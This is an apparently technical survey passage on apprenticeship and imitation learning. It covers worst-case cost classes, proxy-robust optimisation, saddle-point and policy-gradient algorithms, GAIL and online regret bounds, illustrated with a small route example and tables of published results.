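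With time as the only basis cost, for example, a traveller can match the coin-tosser by waiting with probability 1/5 and otherwise taking the long route. Its time cost is exactly 1/3, but it never takes a risk and its L1 distance from the expert is 10/9. This is further away than the one-sided apprentice. Two-sided classes keep the basis costs close, and they keep the behaviour close only if the list is rich enough or the expert's totals are extreme. (A traveller who always takes the short route has a time cost of 0, which no other policy has.)

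Syed and Schapire advise including both versions of a feature only when its relation to the reward is uncertain. Suppose that delay is certainly bad but that some travellers enjoy risk. The list of costs is then time, risk and the negative of risk. Doubling risk alone brings α* to 0, because equal weights on risk and its negative cancel. The apprentice must match the expert's risk of 1/3, but its time cost can be anything from 1/12 to 1/3, and the worst-case program rates all of these equally. The tie-breaking program described earlier picks 1/12, by taking the short route with probability 2/3 and the long route with probability 1/3. Knowing that delay is bad is therefore still useful, even though α* no longer reflects it.

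The limit on the weights also changes the objective. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) allows each weight to take any value between −1 and 1, independently of the others. The adversary then sets w_i to 1 where g_i is positive and to −1 where it is negative, so the gap is |g_1| + … + |g_k|. An exact match is optimal here too. When the match is inexact, the two objectives differ because the sum counts every mismatch, while the maximum counts only the largest.

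### Weights in a Euclidean ball

Another two-sided class allows any weights with w_1² + … + w_k² ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

gap(π) = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of w · g = ‖g‖,

which is the Euclidean distance between the apprentice's list of basis costs and the expert's. The adversary reaches the maximum by pointing its weights in the direction of g. Ho and colleagues use this calculation to show that Abbeel and Ng's matching of basis costs also minimises a worst-case gap. The projection method's trial weights point in the same direction.

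Once again α* is 0 and the apprentice has to match the list. Because the ball has no corners, the maximum can't be reduced to one over a finite set of costs, so the problem is convex but not a linear program. For any policy, the Euclidean distance lies between the largest |g_i| and the sum of all the |g_i|. The one-sided apprentice in the route example has g = (−1/6, −1/6), so the largest |g_i| is 1/6, the Euclidean distance is 0.24 and the sum is 1/3. Its improvement registers as a loss in all three because each class allows negative weights.

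### All costs between −1 and 1

The last class drops the basis costs and contains every cost function with values between −1 and 1. The adversary can now set the cost of each pair separately. It charges 1 wherever the apprentice goes more often than the expert and −1 wherever it goes less often, so

gap(π) = Σ_{s,a} |μ_π(s, a) − μ_E(s, a)|,

the L1 distance between the occupancy measures. It is zero only when the two are identical. The same class arises from Kamoutsi and colleagues' weights if there is one basis cost for each pair, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, use costs between 0 and 1 instead, which halves the gap.

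Here are the gaps of four policies in the route example under each class, with time and risk as the basis costs of the first three:

| Policy | One-sided | Two-sided | Euclidean ball | All bounded costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided apprentice | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Always long | −0.08 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| Always short | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Copy the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

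Apart from the copy, always taking the short route is the policy closest to the expert in occupancy, but it has the largest gap in the one-sided and Euclidean columns. Matching the expert's behaviour is therefore a different goal from matching its basis costs.

Matching occupancies also differs from copying actions. Shani and colleagues built a small test in which each run begins in one of 50 states and the expert moves from any of them to the same next state. Behaviour cloning acts at random in starting states that the demonstrations missed. An apprentice that matches occupancies learns to make the expert's move from those states too, because any other move would take it somewhere the expert never goes. The apprentice did much better than behaviour cloning with few demonstrations, but its advantage almost vanished once the demonstrations covered most starting states.

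With this class, the designer cannot leave a cost off the list, but the apprentice cannot improve on the expert. The apprentice also has to estimate how often the expert visits every state-action pair, instead of just k averages.

### A true cost outside the class

Suppose the traveller cares only about the toll on the long route, but the designer listed only time and risk. The expert never pays the toll. The one-sided apprentice has an occupancy of 1/3 on the long route, so its cost is 1/3 higher than the expert's, although the program guaranteed a cost 1/6 lower.

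To bound such losses in general, take any cost c in C and let e be the largest absolute difference between c_true and c over all pairs. Let D be the L1 distance between the two occupancy measures. Then

ρ_true(π_A) − ρ_true(π_E) = ⟨μ_A − μ_E, c⟩ + ⟨μ_A − μ_E, c_true − c⟩ ≤ α* + D·e ≤ α* + 2e.

The first inner product is at most α* because c is in the class. The second is at most D times the largest error, e, and D is at most 2, so it is at most 2e. Choosing the c that fits best gives the smallest e. Syed and Schapire's guarantee for MWAL contains the same 2e term.

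The average that best fits the toll puts weight 2/3 on time and 1/3 on risk. It assigns a cost of 2/3 to waiting, 1/3 to each route and 0 to the final state, so its largest error is 2/3. The bound is −1/6 + 4/3 = 7/6, which is useless because no policy's toll can exceed 1/2.

Part of the slack comes from replacing D by 2. A designer who knows the expert's full occupancy measure can compute D, which is 1 here, and the bound falls to 1/2. The rest comes from how the calculation measures the error. The flow constraints imply that a cost of 1/2 for waiting, 1/2 for each route and −1/2 for the final state makes every policy's cost exactly 1/6 lower than it is under the best-fitting average. The two costs therefore produce the same gaps, but the new one differs from the toll by only 1/2 on each pair. The bound becomes −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3, which equals the apprentice's loss.

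The factor of 2 is sometimes needed. Suppose the expert always waits and the apprentice takes the long route, so that D = 2 and α* = 0. Suppose also that the true cost is the risk cost plus 0.1 on the long route and in the final state, and the risk cost minus 0.1 on waiting. Then the apprentice's cost is 0.1 and the expert's is −0.1, a difference of 0.2, or 2e.

The flow constraints also explain the toll. They make the expected toll of any policy equal to 2/3 − (2/3) × time cost − (4/3) × risk cost, so lowering both basis costs by 1/6 raises the toll by 1/3. In effect, a traveller who minds only the toll gives time and risk negative weights, which the one-sided class excludes. The two-sided class would have protected this traveller completely, even if nobody had considered the toll when choosing the class.

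Matching offers no such protection when the missing cost is independent of the listed ones. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a row of five cells, with costs proportional to 1, 1/2, 0, −1/2 and −1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell at a time. The expert heads right and then alternates between the last two cells. The apprentice's only basis cost concerns the middle cell. The mirror image of the expert's policy heads left and spends just as much time in the middle cell, but its expected cost is the expert's with the sign reversed. An apprentice could match the expert perfectly on its one basis cost and still learn this policy.

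The expert can reduce the learner's possible cost by demonstrating a worse policy. If the expert alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the only other deterministic policy that matches it alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left. That policy has a higher cost than the demonstration but a far lower one than heading for the left end.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the "teaching risk". This is the most that a change of length 1 in the full list of features can alter the true cost while leaving the learner's list unchanged, when the true weights also have length 1. If the learner matches the teacher exactly on its own list, its true gap is at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full lists. In the row of cells, the teaching risk is 1, the largest possible value. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher tell the learner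 about further features, choosing at each stage the one that reduces this risk most.

Teaching risk depends on the weights and the features but not on the transitions. If time, risk and toll are the full list of features, the toll-averse traveller also has a teaching risk of 1 for a learner that sees only time and risk. But the flow constraints ensure that matching time and risk also matches the toll. A high teaching risk is therefore a reason to look for missing costs, but it does not prove that the apprentice will do badly.

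### Average costs and single runs

All of these guarantees concern expected cost, so even an L1 distance of 0 does not determine the outcome of a single run. For example, as shown earlier, the coin-tossing expert has the same occupancy measure as the mixed policy that waits forever with probability 1/3 and otherwise takes the short route at once. A traveller who waits n times and then leaves has a time cost of 1 − (1/2)^n.

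| Time cost over a run | Coin-tossing expert | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chance that it exceeds 0.9 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

If long delays were disastrous, the mixed policy would be much worse, but no cost in any of the four classes distinguishes the two policies. Every such cost is a sum of costs for individual state-action pairs, so it cannot include an extra penalty for large totals.

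Rare disasters pose a similar problem. A loss of 1 in one run out of a thousand has the same expected cost as a loss of 0.001 in every run. If the designer makes the disaster a basis cost, the one-sided class keeps the disaster's discounted frequency no higher than the expert's when α* ≤ 0. But discounting makes late disasters count for little. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster at step 50 counts about half a percent as much as one at the start.

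Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, compare the whole distribution of returns (the total reward of each run) instead of the average. They measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The two time-cost distributions in the table have the same average, but the distance between them is 1/6. If the distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst tenth of runs differ by at most 10ε.

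This goal requires policies with some memory. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step problem in which every policy that depends only on the state and the step is at least 0.5 away from the expert. Remembering the reward collected so far is enough. If the learner takes each action with the same probability as the expert, given the state, step and running total, it reproduces the expert's return distribution exactly. Because there can be very many running totals, the method rounds each reward to a grid. With grid spacing θ and H steps, the rounding adds an error of at most Hθ in Wasserstein distance.

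When the transition probabilities are known, the problem is again a linear program. Its variables are occupancies of the state, step, running total and action, and the flow constraints have the same form as before. The program minimises the distance between the learner's distribution of returns and the distribution in the demonstrations. In theory, the number of demonstrations needed grows as H²/ε² and does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the learner estimates only one distribution of returns. A simpler algorithm does not need the transition probabilities and counts the expert's actions for each state, step and running total.

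Both algorithms were tested on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps. The experts' choices depended on their history. The entries are average Wasserstein distances in unnormalised returns, which range from 0 to 5.

| Demonstrations | Counting | Linear program | Behaviour cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
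| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

MIMIC-MD is an imitation method that uses the transition probabilities but has no memory of past rewards. Like behaviour cloning, its error levels off at about 0.07 even with more demonstrations. When the experts had no memory either, behaviour cloning did best, with an error of 0.003. The linear program also needs a fine grid. With θ = 0.5 instead of 0.05, its error never fell below about 0.1, which is worse than behaviour cloning.

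The two algorithms need to know the expert's reward, which an apprentice does not. For an unknown reward, Lazzati and Metelli minimise the largest Wasserstein distance over all rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that a number of demonstrations polynomial in the size of the problem is enough, but they assume a solver for this minimisation and give no practical one. Matching the distribution also rules out improving on the expert, as a two-sided class does, because a policy whose returns are better than the expert's in every run is still at a positive distance from the expert.

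### A class drawn around a proxy

The designer may have only a single proxy, a cost that stands in for the true one, instead of a list of basis costs. Optimising a proxy can make the true cost worse, which is known as reward hacking. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the worst case over all rewards whose correlation with the proxy is a given r. They use a reference policy in place of the expert and measure the correlation over the state-action pairs that policy visits.

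In terms of costs, let p be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy's occupancy measure μ_ref. Any true cost with correlation r, scaled in the same way, equals r·p + √(1 − r²)·q, where q also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with p. The adversary chooses q. Its best choice gives

gap(π) = r·⟨μ_π, p⟩ + √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ⟨μ_π, p⟩²), with χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

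The first term is the policy's gain or loss on the proxy. The number χ² measures how far the policy departs from the reference, and subtracting ⟨μ_π, p⟩² removes the part of that departure that the proxy already accounts for. As before, the gap is a Euclidean distance because the adversary points q in the direction of the remaining departure. Copying the reference policy gives 0.

Suppose the reference policy is the coin-tosser and the proxy is the risk cost. A planner that minimises only the proxy may wait for ever. If its policy raises the occupancy of waiting by δ and avoids the long route, the formula gives a gap of δ · (1.84·√(1 − r²) − 1.06·r), which is negative only when r is above 0.87. If a traveller minds time and risk equally, the true cost has a correlation of r = 1/2 with the proxy, so the method keeps to the reference policy. Waiting for ever would have raised this traveller's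 true cost from 1/3 to 1/2.

The reference policy never takes the long route, however, so the correlation does not constrain that route's cost, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily large. The method therefore excludes the action that let the one-sided apprentice beat the expert. A designer with trustworthy basis costs loses that advantage by using this class.

Liu and colleagues also give a linear version, in which the reward must have the right correlation and be a combination of known features with nonnegative weights. They compared both versions with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The table converts their results to cost gaps relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations, so negative numbers are improvements.

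| Task | Method | Gap under the actual true cost | Worst gap, any correlated cost | Worst gap, linear costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | ORPO | −16.9 | 19,600 | 0.69 |
| Traffic control | Max-min | −12.7 | 268 | 0.06 |
| Traffic control | Linear max-min | −16.5 | 11,900 | −0.20 |
| Pandemic response | ORPO | 1.0 | 5,310,000 | 2.41 |
| Pandemic response | Max-min | −1.3 | 63 | 1.11 |
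| Pandemic response | Linear max-min | −3.7 | 682,000 | −0.65 |

The max-min version greatly reduces the worst gap, but copying the reference policy would have reduced it to 0. Its training therefore ended far from the optimum of its own objective, and the worst-case figures don't guarantee that it beats the reference policy. The figures also leave out runs that visit pairs the reference policy never visited. The linear version does guarantee an improvement on the reference policy across its smaller class. But when Liu and colleagues evaluated it with the features of the true reward, which include one that the proxy lacks, its worst gaps rose to 0.12 and 0.17, so the improvement was no longer guaranteed.

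The designer must also choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic control. Training with r = 0.9 rather than 0.3 raised the worst gap at a correlation of 0.3 from 268 to about 95,000.

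## Solving the problem when the states are too many to list

The linear program has a variable for every state-action pair. A solver can handle a grid of 65,536 cells, but most practical problems are far larger. If ten sensors describe a car's surroundings and each has ten possible readings, there are 10^10 states, and every further sensor multiplies that number by ten. With five actions, the program would have 50 billion variables. The designer would also need to know every transition probability. The solution would be a table of action probabilities for each state, which would be too big to store. The dual program is no easier, and MWAL and the projection method would have to solve a decision process of this size in every round.

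One approach is to describe the occupancy measure and the values by a few coefficients, which keeps the problem convex. Another is to represent the policy by a neural network and improve it by gradient steps. The problem is then no longer convex, so most of the guarantees are lost, but this approach has worked on much larger problems.

### A few coefficients instead of a long list

Kamoutsi and colleagues start from the saddle-point form, in which the apprentice chooses μ to minimise L = ⟨μ − μ_E, σ⟩ and the adversary chooses the values u and weights w to maximise it. They fix n occupancy features φ_1, …, φ_n, each a probability distribution over state-action pairs, and q value features b_1, …, b_q, each a function of the state with values between −1 and 1. Then they allow only

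μ = θ_1 φ_1 + … + θ_n φ_n and u = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_q b_q.

The coefficients θ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The vector λ has length at most β/√q, where β is a constant of at least 2. This bound keeps u between −β and β. L is still linear in θ and linear in (λ, w), so the problem remains convex for the apprentice and concave for the adversary. It now has n + q + k variables, however many states there are. The paper calls it the linearly relaxed saddle-point problem.

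This restriction may exclude the best policy. In the route example, suppose the designer has one occupancy feature for waiting, one for the final state and one that splits evenly between the two routes. The apprentice then cannot prefer the long route to the short one. Waiting is its only remaining way to reduce risk, so its best policy waits with probability 1/5 and takes each route with probability 2/5. This policy has time and risk costs of 2/9 each and a worst-case gap of −1/9. The unrestricted apprentice never waits and achieves a worst-case gap of −1/6.

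### The three updates

The algorithm is a form of stochastic mirror descent. Mirror descent is a gradient method whose steps suit the shape of the set it searches. For a list of probabilities, it multiplies each one by an exponential factor and rescales them to sum to 1, as MWAL does with its weights. The algorithm is stochastic because it estimates the gradient from random draws, using a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the algorithm chooses.

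The algorithm starts with equal θ_i, equal w_j and λ = 0, and estimates the expert's basis costs m_j from the demonstrations. With a step size h, each round makes three updates:

1. **Occupancies.** Pick a feature i uniformly at random, draw a pair (s, a) from φ_i, and ask the simulator for a next state s′. Compute the sampled slack σ̂ = c_w(s, a) − [u(s) − γu(s′)]/(1 − γ). Multiply θ_i by exp(−h·n·(σ̂ + 2β/(1 − γ))) and rescale θ to sum to 1.
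2. **Values.** Draw a starting state s_0. Draw a feature i with probability θ_i, then a pair (s, a) from φ_i and a next state s′. Add (hβ²/q) · (b_j(s_0) − [b_j(s) − γb_j(s′)]/(1 − γ)) to each λ_j. If λ is now too long, shrink it to length β/√q.
3. **Cost weights.** Draw a feature i with probability θ_i and a pair (s, a) from φ_i. Multiply each w_j by exp(h·(c_j(s, a) − m_j)) and rescale w to sum to 1.

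The occupancy update moves probability away from features with high slack. The value update raises the penalty on the flow constraints that μ violates, and the weight update favours basis costs on which the apprentice does worse than the expert. The constant 2β/(1 − γ) in the occupancy update is the same for every feature, so it does not move the saddle point. It keeps the bracket positive, which improves the theoretical bound by a factor of n.

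After N rounds, the algorithm averages θ over all rounds, computes μ from that average, and divides μ by its state totals to get a policy. It does not solve a decision process in any round. The first update changes one coefficient before rescaling, and the other two take time proportional to q and k.

For small ε, the theorem asks for a number of rounds of order

N ≈ β² n log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)² ε²).

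With enough demonstrations, the policy then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ_true(π) ≤ ρ_true(π_E) + α* + ε + approximation error.

The formula for N does not include the number of states. Doubling the number of occupancy features doubles N, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies N by 100.

More rounds do not reduce the approximation error, which depends only on the features. The paper bounds it by

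2/(1 − γ) · (β · e_μ + e_u),

where e_μ is the L1 distance from the apprentice's ideal occupancy measure to the nearest combination of occupancy features, and e_u is the largest error, over all states, of the best approximation to a certain value function. This bound can be very loose. With the merged routes above and exact value features, e_μ is 1/6 and the bound is 4/3 for β = 2, while the actual loss is 1/18. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if e_μ is below 0.005, because no gap can exceed 2 anyway.

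### Occupancies that belong to no policy

In the full problem, the adversary can penalise a violation of any flow constraint, but when u is a combination of q features, it can penalise only q weighted sums of the violations. All q sums can be zero even when μ is not the occupancy measure of any policy. Dividing μ by its total in each state still produces a policy, but that policy's occupancy measure may be far from μ, and its costs may be far from those computed from μ.

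Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest using the optimal value function of each basis cost as the value features, and state that these can represent the value function the method needs. The route example is a counterexample. A traveller who cares only about time takes the short route at no cost, and one who cares only about risk takes the long route at no cost. Both optimal value functions are therefore zero in every state, so no combination of them can equal the dual value at the start, which is 1/6.

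With these features, u is always zero, so nothing enforces the flow constraints. The lowest-cost μ puts all its weight on the final state, which leaves the action at the start undetermined. Suppose the solver stops slightly early, with 0.99 on the final state and 0.01 on waiting. The time cost then appears to be 0.01 and the worst-case gap −0.32. But waiting is the only action at the start with any occupancy, so the division gives a policy that waits forever, and its true gap is 2/3.

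Without further assumptions, the value function in e_u is that of whichever policy the algorithm returns, under that policy's worst basis cost. The designer does not know this policy in advance, so the value features have to suit many policies, including bad ones. The paper also proves a version of the bound in which the features need only represent the optimal value function under the dual cost. This version replaces ε_sad, which measures how far the algorithm's answer is from a saddle point, with 3ε_sad. It also assumes that the restricted adversary can match any penalty the full adversary could impose. The paper's example of value features that meet this condition is a matrix with orthonormal rows, which needs at least as many features as there are states.

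A more practical suggestion in the paper is to take the occupancy measures of known policies, such as hand-written rules or several easily obtained but imperfect experts, and use them as occupancy features. Every weighted average of occupancy measures satisfies the flow constraints, so the adversary no longer has to enforce them. In the route example, the features "always short" and "always long" are enough to reach α*, with coefficients 1/3 and 2/3. The apprentice doesn't have to compute a policy by division, since it can draw one of the known policies at the start and keep to it. However, it can do no better than the best mixture of the policies it was given.

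### What the experiment covers, and an L1 version

The paper's only experiment used a 16 by 16 grid, where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. There were five random basis costs, and the expert was optimal for the first. Over 20 runs for each number of demonstrations, the learned policy came close to the expert's cost even with a modest number of demonstrations. The experiment used no features, because 256 states are few enough to list. It therefore illustrates how the number of demonstrations affects the saddle-point policy, but it does not test the approximation error, the main risk of the method.

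Kamoutsi and colleagues presented a related method at a 2019 workshop and published a revised version in 2022. It minimises the sum of absolute gaps described earlier, without an adversary. It writes μ as a combination of features whose coefficients may be negative, and adds a penalty of 1/ε times the total amount by which μ is negative or breaks the flow constraints. It then runs stochastic gradient descent on the penalised objective, sampling one state-action pair and one state at each step to estimate the penalty's gradient.

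The 2022 theorem compares the result with every μ that the features can express, including those that break the constraints, but it penalises each violation with a weight of at least 1/ε. If no combination of features satisfies the constraints exactly, choosing a smaller ε can therefore make the guarantee worse. The large penalty also makes the gradients large, so the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Each step also sums over all the state-action pairs that lead to the drawn state, which requires the transition probabilities, whereas the saddle-point algorithm needs only a simulator.

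### Policy gradients on the worst-case gap

Ho and colleagues work directly with the policy. They represent it by a neural network that takes a description of the state and returns action probabilities, and they adjust the network's parameters to lower the worst-case gap. The gap is a maximum over costs, but its gradient is simple. If c* is the only worst cost for the current policy, it stays the worst, or nearly so, after a small change to the policy, and the expert's cost doesn't depend on the policy at all. Hence

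∇ gap(π) = ∇ ρ_{c*}(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted cost under c* of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The second equality is the standard policy-gradient formula. It makes actions with high later costs less likely. The apprentice can estimate every part of it by running its own policy.

Each round therefore runs the policy, finds c*, and takes one gradient step. For the linear classes, c* is easy to find because the earlier formulas for the worst cost apply directly.

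In the route example, suppose the apprentice never waits and takes the short route with probability p. A gradient step raises p when it is below 1/3, where the worst cost is time, and lowers p when it is above 1/3, where the worst cost is risk. With small steps, the policy itself settles close to p = 1/3, whereas MWAL reaches 1/3 only on average.

Gradient estimates are very noisy, so Ho and colleagues also adapted trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one step. The worst cost may change during the step, but they can recompute it by reweighting the trajectories they already have.

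Because the gap is not convex in the action probabilities, the method is only guaranteed to find a local minimum. To measure how much this hurts performance, Ho and colleagues compared the method with the exact linear program on 64 by 64 grids, where it reached at least 98% of the linear program's performance. On a grid with 65,536 states, the method took about 4 minutes, while the linear program took an average of 10. This test used exact gradients, so it measures the effect of local minima without noise.

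The next experiment used a driving simulator with continuous states. The policy took 610 numbers as input, mostly distances to road edges and other cars, and the task was to imitate three human driving styles.

| Style | Human speed (km/h) | Apprentice's speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.2 | 147.8 |
| Evasive | 149.5 | 110.4 |
| Tailgating | 115.3 | 97.6 |

Ho and colleagues say the behaviour resembled the demonstrations, but the evasive apprentice was 26% slower than the human. An earlier method, which was given the full state and the car's dynamics, produced evasive driving at 150.1 km/h. Still, these states are too many to list in any linear program over occupancies.

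### How a cost regulariser becomes a divergence

A linear class needs a good list of basis costs. The class of all bounded costs needs no list, but it makes the apprentice match the estimated occupancy measure pair by pair. In a large problem, a few demonstrations visit almost none of the pairs, so an exact match would mean never visiting any of the others. Ho and Ermon look for something in between. They let the adversary choose any cost function, but subtract a charge R(c), called a cost regulariser. The apprentice then minimises

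G(μ) = max over all c of [ ⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩ − R(c) ].

In convex analysis, this maximum is called the convex conjugate of R, evaluated at μ − μ_E. It is convex in μ for any R, because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in μ. Different regularisers give different objectives:

| Charge R(c) | What the apprentice minimises |
|---|---|
| 0 for costs in C, infinite for all others | The worst-case gap over C |
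| 0 for every cost | 0 if μ = μ_E, infinite otherwise |
| ½ Σ c(s, a)² | ½ Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_E(s, a))² |
| The charge below | Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus a constant |

The worst-case gap is thus a special case. The third row follows from maximising dc − c²/2 separately for each pair, where d is the difference in occupancy. The maximum is at c = d, where the expression equals d²/2.

Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows only negative costs and charges

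R(c) = Σ μ_E(s, a) · g(c(s, a)), with g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

The charge is large when an expert pair has a cost close to 0, the highest cost allowed. To find G, consider a single pair and write μ and μ_E for its two occupancies. The adversary maximises

(μ − μ_E)c − μ_E g(c) = μc + μ_E log(1 − e^c).

The terms in μ_E c cancel. Now let D = e^c, which lies between 0 and 1 because c is negative. The expression becomes

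μ log D + μ_E log(1 − D).

This is the score of a classifier that sees a state-action pair and assigns probability D to its having come from the apprentice. Setting the derivative to zero gives D = μ/(μ + μ_E). If we substitute this back and sum over all pairs, we get

G(μ) = KL(μ ‖ M) + KL(μ_E ‖ M) − 2 log 2, where M = (μ + μ_E)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution to the second. The sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, though many authors define it as half this sum. The sum is 0 when the measures are equal and 2 log 2, about 1.39, when no state-action pair has positive weight under both.

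In the route example with the coin-tossing expert, the divergence is 0.26 for always taking the short route, 0.51 for the one-sided apprentice and 0.83 for always taking the long route. The L1 distance gives the same order. By both measures, the one-sided apprentice is therefore a worse imitation than always taking the short route, even though the apprentice beats the expert by 1/6 on both time and risk and the short route is riskier than the expert.

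### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The resulting algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL a policy network produces behaviour and a classifier network computes D. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
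2. Take a gradient step on the classifier to make it better at separating these pairs from the expert's.
3. Take a TRPO step on the policy, using log D as the cost.

The policy's cost is highest where the classifier assigns the lowest probability to the behaviour being the expert's. Step 3 can also include a reward for random behaviour, the causal entropy term discussed earlier.

The cost changes as the apprentice changes, so it is risky to read it as the expert's cost. If the apprentice matches the expert exactly, the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere and the cost is the same for every state-action pair. Successful training can therefore end with a cost that makes every policy optimal and so contains no information about what the expert wanted.

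In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, most of which involve moving a jointed body. The experts were policies trained on the true cost. The baselines were behaviour cloning and the policy-gradient method of Ho and colleagues, run with each of two linear classes. The table gives scores on six of the tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

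| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Euclidean ball | One-sided class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Walker | 4 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.39 | −0.46 | −1.32 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Reacher | 4 | 0.82 | – | – | −0.61 |

These results made adversarial imitation popular. GAIL matched the expert in three of the six tasks with very little expert data, since each demonstration had only about 50 state-action pairs. But on Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, GAIL did worse than random behaviour with four demonstrations, and adding the entropy term raised its score only to 0.28. With 11 demonstrations it caught up with behaviour cloning.

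GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training used 75 million state-action pairs from this interaction on Humanoid and 25 million on Hopper, compared with about 200 from the expert. This makes GAIL much better suited to a simulator than to a real car. Behaviour cloning needs no interaction with the environment.

Methods using the linear cost classes did worse than random behaviour on Ant. Ho and Ermon attribute this to the lack of a cost in these classes that explains the expert's behaviour well. But the experiment doesn't show whether the classes or poor optimisation caused the failure, and later results suggest that the classes were not the only cause.

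### Learning online

Shani and colleagues consider an apprentice whose mistakes count while it is still learning. They measure its regret, which is the worst-case total excess over the expert across K episodes:

Regret(K) = max over c in C of Σ_k [cost of π_k under c − cost of π_E under c].

Each episode has H steps, C contains every cost between 0 and 1, and costs are undiscounted. The maximum is outside the sum, so the adversary must use one cost for all K episodes. Dividing this maximum by K gives the worst-case gap of the mixed policy that draws one of the K policies at random, as in MWAL.

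In MWAL, the apprentice makes a best reply in every round. Here both sides take one step of mirror descent per episode:

- The apprentice multiplies π(a | s) by exp(−hQ(s, a)) and rescales, where Q is its estimate of the later cost under the adversary's current cost function.
- The adversary adds to each pair's cost a multiple of the difference between the apprentice's estimated occupancy and the expert's. It then clips the cost to lie between 0 and 1.

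The apprentice does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates them as it goes. It also subtracts a bonus from the cost of pairs it has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore. With N demonstrations, S states and A actions, the regret is with high probability at most of order

√(H⁴S²AK) + K·√(H³SA/N),

leaving out logarithms. The proof adds the regret of the apprentice against a changing cost, the regret of the adversary against a changing policy, and the error in the expert's estimated occupancies. Per episode, the first term shrinks as 1/√K, but the second stays the same however long the apprentice practises, because only further demonstrations can reduce it.

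The apprentice needs to explore even though it only has to follow an expert. Shani and colleagues point out that with few demonstrations the apprentice often reaches states the expert never showed, and must learn how to get back. In a small test with 400 random seeds, regret was consistently lower with the bonus than without.

The bound in this theorem grows with the number of states, S, so it does not solve the problem of too many states. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants, the first term takes 400 million episodes to fall to 0.1 per step. For large problems, Shani and colleagues use neural networks in the same two-step scheme, without a guarantee. Training was more stable when they limited how quickly the cost could change between similar state-action pairs.

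With 10 demonstrations per task, this version did better than GAIL on a similar set of control tasks. A version with costs linear in the state features did almost as well as the one with a neural cost, so a linear class can be enough for these tasks even if it does not contain the true cost. Some of the failures in the 2016 table may therefore have come from the choice of features or from the optimiser. The optimiser also made a big difference in the newer tests, where replacing TRPO with a method that reuses old data improved all the algorithms, including GAIL.

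### Does adversarial training converge?

The minimax problem behind GAIL is convex in the occupancy measure, but not in the parameters of a policy network. When two players take small steps against each other, their choices can circle around the solution without reaching it. Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid this by averaging the coefficients θ, which averages the occupancy measures. Without convexity, GAIL cannot do the same, because averaging the parameters of several networks does not average their behaviour. It returns its latest policy instead.

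According to Kamoutsi and colleagues, by 2021 researchers had proved convergence to the best policy only in special cases. Cai and colleagues proved it in 2019 for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and Zhang and colleagues in 2020 for neural networks in decision processes with a linear structure. Shani and colleagues say that Zhang's proof assumes the apprentice can always reach any state the expert reaches, which removes the need to explore. For general decision processes, Chen and colleagues had proved only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may still be bad.

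GAIL also has practical problems. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists unstable training among them and cites a proof that gradients can explode when the policy is deterministic. The route example suggests why. If the apprentice never waits and the expert sometimes does, the best classifier gives waiting a cost of log 0, which is minus infinity. If the two share no state–action pair, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, however similar their behaviour is in other respects.

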